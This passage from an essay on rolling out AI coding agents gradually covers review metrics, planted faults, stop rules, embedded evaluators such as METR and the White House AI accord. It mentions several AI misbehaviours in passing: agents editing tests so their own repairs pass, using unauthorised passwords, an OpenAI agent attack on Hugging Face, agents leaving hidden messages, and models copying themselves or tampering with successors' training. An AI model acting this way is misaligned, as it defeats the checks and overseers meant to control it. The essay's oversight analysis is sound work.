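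Much of the burden fell on reviewers. The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had twice as many. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share that received a written comment from a person fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. AI reviewers filled the gap. The proportion of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, which is mildly reassuring, but He and colleagues point out that this measure does not capture defects, incidents or code that is hard to maintain.

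Open-source projects show a similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations and found that people reviewed about 80 per cent of pull requests that showed no trace of AI. The rate was typically 8 percentage points lower where AI had helped, and it fell below 30 per cent for "fleet operators", apparently people who run many agents at once. The 8-point gap disappeared when the analysis gave each contributor equal weight, so a few very prolific people may account for most of it.

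A company can also produce more code without delivering much more to its customers. According to MIT Sloan's article *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, and that downloads did not rise to match. If the invented company had measured only coding activity, it could have recorded nearly three times as much while its clients noticed little difference. Similarly, the digitised brigade of 1997 fought no better even though its prototypes met their requirements.

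The invented company therefore records output but doesn't let it decide anything:

| Measure | Who records it | What it decides |
|---|---|---|
| Changes completed per engineer | Software | Nothing by itself |
| Days from a fault report to a repair that holds for 30 days | Client support staff | Whether the agent is useful |
| Serious incidents within 90 days of a change | The data office, which hides who or what wrote the change from the assessors | Whether the agent is safe enough |
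| Share of planted faults that reviewers catch | The data office | Whether approval still means anything |
| Cost of each lasting repair | Finance staff | Whether the agent is worth its price |

The planted faults are mistakes that the data office slips into proposed changes and removes before the changes go live. The last measure matters because agents can be expensive. At the company that He and colleagues studied, monthly spending on one AI tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer in nine months, and spending per pull request rose more than tenfold.

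The study also suggests that a maintenance company should expect a smaller gain than the headline figure. Adoption raised output by 44 per cent in code repositories created since 2022, but by only 12 per cent in older ones, and the smaller gain could have been due to chance. The newer repositories also used newer technology, so age may not fully explain the difference.

### Gates and stop rules

The company writes down three gates before the trial starts:

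- **Before the first pair starts.** The security firm has spent two weeks attacking the agent without reaching any client's data, and staff have practised undoing a bad change in under an hour.
- **Before each later pair starts.** Reviewers caught at least 80 per cent of the planted faults in the past month, and nobody has an unexplained halt on file. Otherwise the next pair waits a month.
- **At the end of the ninth month.** The company keeps the agent only if clients got lasting repairs at least 15 per cent sooner. It widens permissions only if the incident figures also rule out a doubling. If they leave that open, a person goes on approving every change.

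The monthly gates leave out lasting repairs, because a repair has to hold for 30 days before it counts. At the end of the third month, the data office would have complete figures only for repairs from the first two months. A two-week test would give figures sooner, but it would count repairs that fail in the third week as successes.

A sequential test like Abraham Wald's can stop the trial between gates. The test keeps a score that starts at 1. It compares a rate of one serious incident per 50 changes with the usual one per 100, so each agent change followed by a serious incident doubles the score, and each change without one multiplies it by 0.98/0.99. The trial stops if the score reaches 20.

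If the agent doubled the rate, the score would reach 20 after about 800 changes on average, in the middle of the fourth month. Eight of the twelve teams would have the agent by then. Incidents can take weeks to discover, so the stop would come even later. The company could start one team at a time instead of two, which would halve the exposure in each month and double the length of the rollout.

Some events should halt every agent at once, whatever the score. The company lists three: an agent uses a password nobody gave it, deletes data that staff cannot restore, or contacts a system outside the client's own. Any employee may call a halt, but only the audit committee may lift one caused by these events, and it must record why. In OpenAI's case, the staff who answered the June alarm could also let the work continue, and they did.

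### A sample page of doctrine

By the fifth month, the invented company's manual might contain a page like this one.

> **Repairs to live billing systems**
> Version 3 is valid for 90 days or until the supplier changes the model, whichever comes first.
>
> *What to delegate*
> - Give the agent faults that a test can reproduce, updates to outside software, and missing tests.
> - Make any change to how an invoice is calculated yourself. In month two the agent mistook a rounding rule that a client had asked for for a fault, and changed it.
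> - If two clients describe a fault differently, ring them both before repairing it yourself.
>
> *What to check*
> - Before you approve a change, write one sentence on what it could break. Reviewers who did this caught more planted faults.
> - Approve no more than four of the agent's changes a day. Pass the rest to a colleague or leave them until the next day.
> - If a change touches payments, run last month's invoices through the old and new versions and compare the totals.
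>
> *When to halt*
> - Halt the agent if it tries the same failed repair three times, or edits a test so that its own repair will pass.
> - Undo the change first, then ring the safety lead, who may alter or cancel any agent's work.
> - Between 10 p.m. and 7 a.m. the agent may prepare repairs, but approve one only if a client's service is down.

The role of safety lead comes from the study of agent teams, where the best remedy was to give one programmer that role along with a written specification. Most of the other rules concern people. The rule about invoices includes the event that led to it, so a later team can tell whether the reason still applies and delete the rule if it doesn't. The company should add a similar note to the other rules.

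The company would need people as well as a manual to pass all of this on. The 11th Air Assault Division's methods spread mainly through people who had practised them, while the Army's written guidance arrived two years late. The company could send an engineer from an experienced team to work with each new pair for two weeks, and make one named person responsible for updating the manual every month. The manual should also record failed ideas so that later teams don't repeat them.

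### Who decides at the gate

| Gatekeeper | What it knows best | Its stake in the answer | Its power to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| A military sponsor | The unit and its work | A career and a budget may depend on success | Can end the trial, but seldom has to justify continuing |
| A drug regulator | The data that the company has to submit | Blame for harm, and some blame for delay | Can forbid the sale |
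| An AI lab | The model and how people use it | Revenue and reputation | Can hold back only its own model |
| A government that reviews AI models | Secret information about attackers | National security, and politics | Large in principle, but uncertain while reviews are voluntary |

The drug regulator has the most useful combination of traits, because it has no share in the profits and can reject a drug. Much of its influence comes before it makes any decision, since developers know roughly what evidence it wants and abandon many weak drugs without applying. This is one reason it approves most of the applications it receives. AI labs have no comparable standard to prepare for, as the different treatment of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol showed.

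The American government could set one. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported in May that the government had signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The June order called for a framework for voluntary reviews, and officials finished the framework by 1 August. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before a briefing, and that the White House would not say whether it planned to publish them. Officials may need to keep the tests secret, since a lab could train its model to pass them. They could still publish what happens when a model fails, who decides and how a company can appeal.

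A company that only uses an agent has none of these gatekeepers inside it. The nearest equivalent is the sponsor, usually the manager who bought the agent and promised savings. In the invented company, the engineering staff write the procedures, the data office does the counting, and the audit committee makes the final decision. The committee's members are not fully impartial, because they also want the company to save money. Giving two clients seats on the committee would help, because clients would suffer the outages and gain little from cheaper repairs.

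### Embedded evaluators and the White House accord

Labs have begun to bring in embedded evaluators, who could do the data office's job. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), these outsiders have employee-like access, so they can watch a model being trained, follow the decisions about its use and talk to staff. This lets them check whether a company keeps its promises, which someone who receives only the finished model can't do.

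Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture, a consulting firm, in September 2026, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. In October, Anthropic gave access to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio as an evaluator and says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they examine. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026), a French news article, reports that the METR team has six members and can publish its conclusions without a company veto.

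METR's first results, on 5 November, suggest why this freedom is useful, because they include a kind of disagreement that a lab is unlikely to publish about its own assessment. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

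Readers can't easily check who was right. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic had a fair reason, which was to withhold information that could speed up competitors' work. METR was free to disclose the redactions and to list the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. The public therefore gets an outsider's verdict but has to take much of the reasoning on trust.

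That trust depends on METR's independence, which Gyges (2026) denies in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges also argues that Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it grants. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but a bank cannot remove its supervisor. METR's November reports, published after Gyges wrote, suggest that evaluators with friends at a company can still contradict it, but the argument about authority still holds.

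Evaluators' funding is another weakness. Anthropic pays Accenture to evaluate it, and *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) describes doubts about the independence of the whole AI evaluation field and the state of its science.

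The White House Accord on Super Intelligence asks for outside evaluators across the industry. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

1. The company monitors what its models can do and how they behave, during training and in use.
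2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that someone corrects the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

The arrangement resembles the invented company's, and a firm of 100 people could afford a small version of it. It is an incomplete gate because no layer that Mascellino describes gives the outside auditor power to stop a release, and the accord creates no legal requirements, although Trump called it morally binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and "police yourselves".

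The Pentagon's test office could not stop a purchase either, and its finding in 1997 did not stop the Army. But Congress had created the office and guaranteed its right to report, so the Army could not end its access after a bad review. Amodei wants something similar for AI and includes embedded evaluators among five principles for a federal law. If such a law protected the evaluators' access and paid them from outside the company, it would answer most of Gyges's objection.

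### Should someone qualify the agent or the organisation?

Two other proposals overlap with this design, both from a group of more than 100 researchers, company staff and officials from 13 countries. After a meeting in Singapore in May 2026, the group contributed to ten principles for managing the risks of AI agents. One is "validated deployment", which is grouped with resistance to attack and the stability of systems with several agents. The group also recommends cautious, graduated rollouts modelled on clinical trials to study how AI affects people's mental health.

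The principle is sensible, but a company that adopts it must still decide how much validation is enough. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* reports that there is no widely accepted standard. Developers rely on their own thresholds, and only 7 to 8 per cent of the tests in open-source agent projects cover matters such as security, speed or recovery from failure. A company can answer the question for one agent in one workplace by running a trial with written gates. If it publishes its thresholds, other companies can criticise them.

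The proposal in *War on the Rocks* that the armed forces organise agents under commanders and qualify them on real missions is closer to an experimental unit. With a commander, one named person answers for what an agent does, a responsibility that software companies often leave unassigned. Real missions also produce evidence that a laboratory can't. But an agent's qualification is only as reliable as the team around it. The riflemen in Georgia opened fire too early even though their robots worked, and the reviewers in He's study commented on a smaller share of changes as their workload grew. Air forces license pilots as well as aircraft, and a company should likewise qualify a particular team with a particular agent, then retest both when either changes much.

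### The model is replaced before the trial ends

The invented trial takes a year, including three months of preparation. During the period that He and colleagues studied, three major new models came out in about five months. METR estimates that capabilities are now advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times (reported in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). By the time the company knows whether the agent is useful, it may be unable to buy the version it tested.

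The best reply is that many of the lessons concern the organisation and still apply when the model changes. This part of the reply is sound. Reviewers' workload in He's study kept growing through all three model releases, so a company that had learned in October to limit it would still have needed the limit in April. A rule about who answers the telephone at night would also still be needed.

Failure rates carry over less well to a new version of the model, and the objection still holds for rare failures. The company can test each new version on a few hundred old faults and return every team to closer checking if the results differ much. That would catch an obviously worse version but not a new kind of rare mistake, and a better model may make mistakes that are harder for reviewers to see. The company could ask its supplier to keep the old version available for nine months, but it would then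 be working with an out-of-date tool.

### Competitors do not wait

A gradual rollout loses less output than it may seem. In the invented company, the six pairs wait between zero and five months, two and a half on average. If the agent eventually raises a team's output by the 46 per cent that He and colleagues estimate, a team that waits two and a half months loses a little over one month of ordinary output, once. At the 12 per cent they found for older code, it loses about nine days. A single bad outage could cause a larger loss. Companies also seem to need the time, since developers in the study gained about 12 per cent when they first used AI and much more with practice.

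This reply works for companies that use agents, but not for labs, where a lead of a few months may be very valuable. Amodei believes Anthropic's example can lead other labs to raise their standards, because they compete for the same recruits, and says this works best for a company that is ahead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic must then race to stay ahead, and that other labs race in response. Both writers want legislation. When one lab waits alone, this mostly changes which lab leads. A rule that applied to every lab would let each one wait without losing its place, at least within one country.

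### Bystanders have not consented

Patients in a drug trial agree to take part and can leave. The invented company could give its clients similar rights by telling them about the trial and letting them insist on human repairs. It could also compensate them for outages. A client who opts out slightly weakens the comparison, but that is acceptable.

The people who use the clients' services are harder to consult. A hotel guest whose booking disappears has never heard of the maintenance company, and nobody can ask every guest in advance. The company therefore has to limit the possible harm to them by confining the agent to reversible changes. It should also pay for the harm it causes. Amodei argues that obeying a future AI law should not shield companies from liability, and Mowshowitz agrees, though he thinks liability is not enough on its own.

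Supporters of a trial may also point out that an ordinary rollout would expose the same people faster and without any records. That is true, and it is a good reason to prefer a staged rollout to a sudden one, but it does not show that the guests agreed to either. Hugging Face never agreed to its part in OpenAI's test, and no consent form could have covered it, because OpenAI did not know that its agents would go there. The reply therefore works for clients, but because only containment can protect outsiders like these, it works for them only as far as the company can keep the agent away.

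### Some dangers arise before any outside use

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the most serious risks appear inside a lab, long before release. A model that goes wrong might run copies of itself on the lab's computers without permission, or tamper with the training of its successor. Apollo Research is preparing to become an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in the conclusion. However, the attack on Hugging Face supports its argument, because it came mostly from an unreleased research model.

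A trial at a customer's workplace can't help here, but a lab could set up its own experimental unit by giving each new model to a few randomly chosen research teams and having embedded evaluators keep the records. Apollo Research notes that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on the model, for instance whether its monitors cover every use. Such a unit is well suited to finding gaps in those procedures. In May 2026, it would have had a fair chance of noticing that agents were leaving one another messages.

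The reply fails for dangers that a lab could not survive or reverse. An experimental unit learns by letting things go wrong on a small scale, as happened with the British scouts' report in 1927 and the riflemen's ambush in Georgia. If a model copied itself to computers outside the lab, the first failure might be irreversible, even if only two teams had been using the model. Before the first team starts, a lab needs evidence that such a failure is unlikely, from tests in isolated systems and from studying the model itself.
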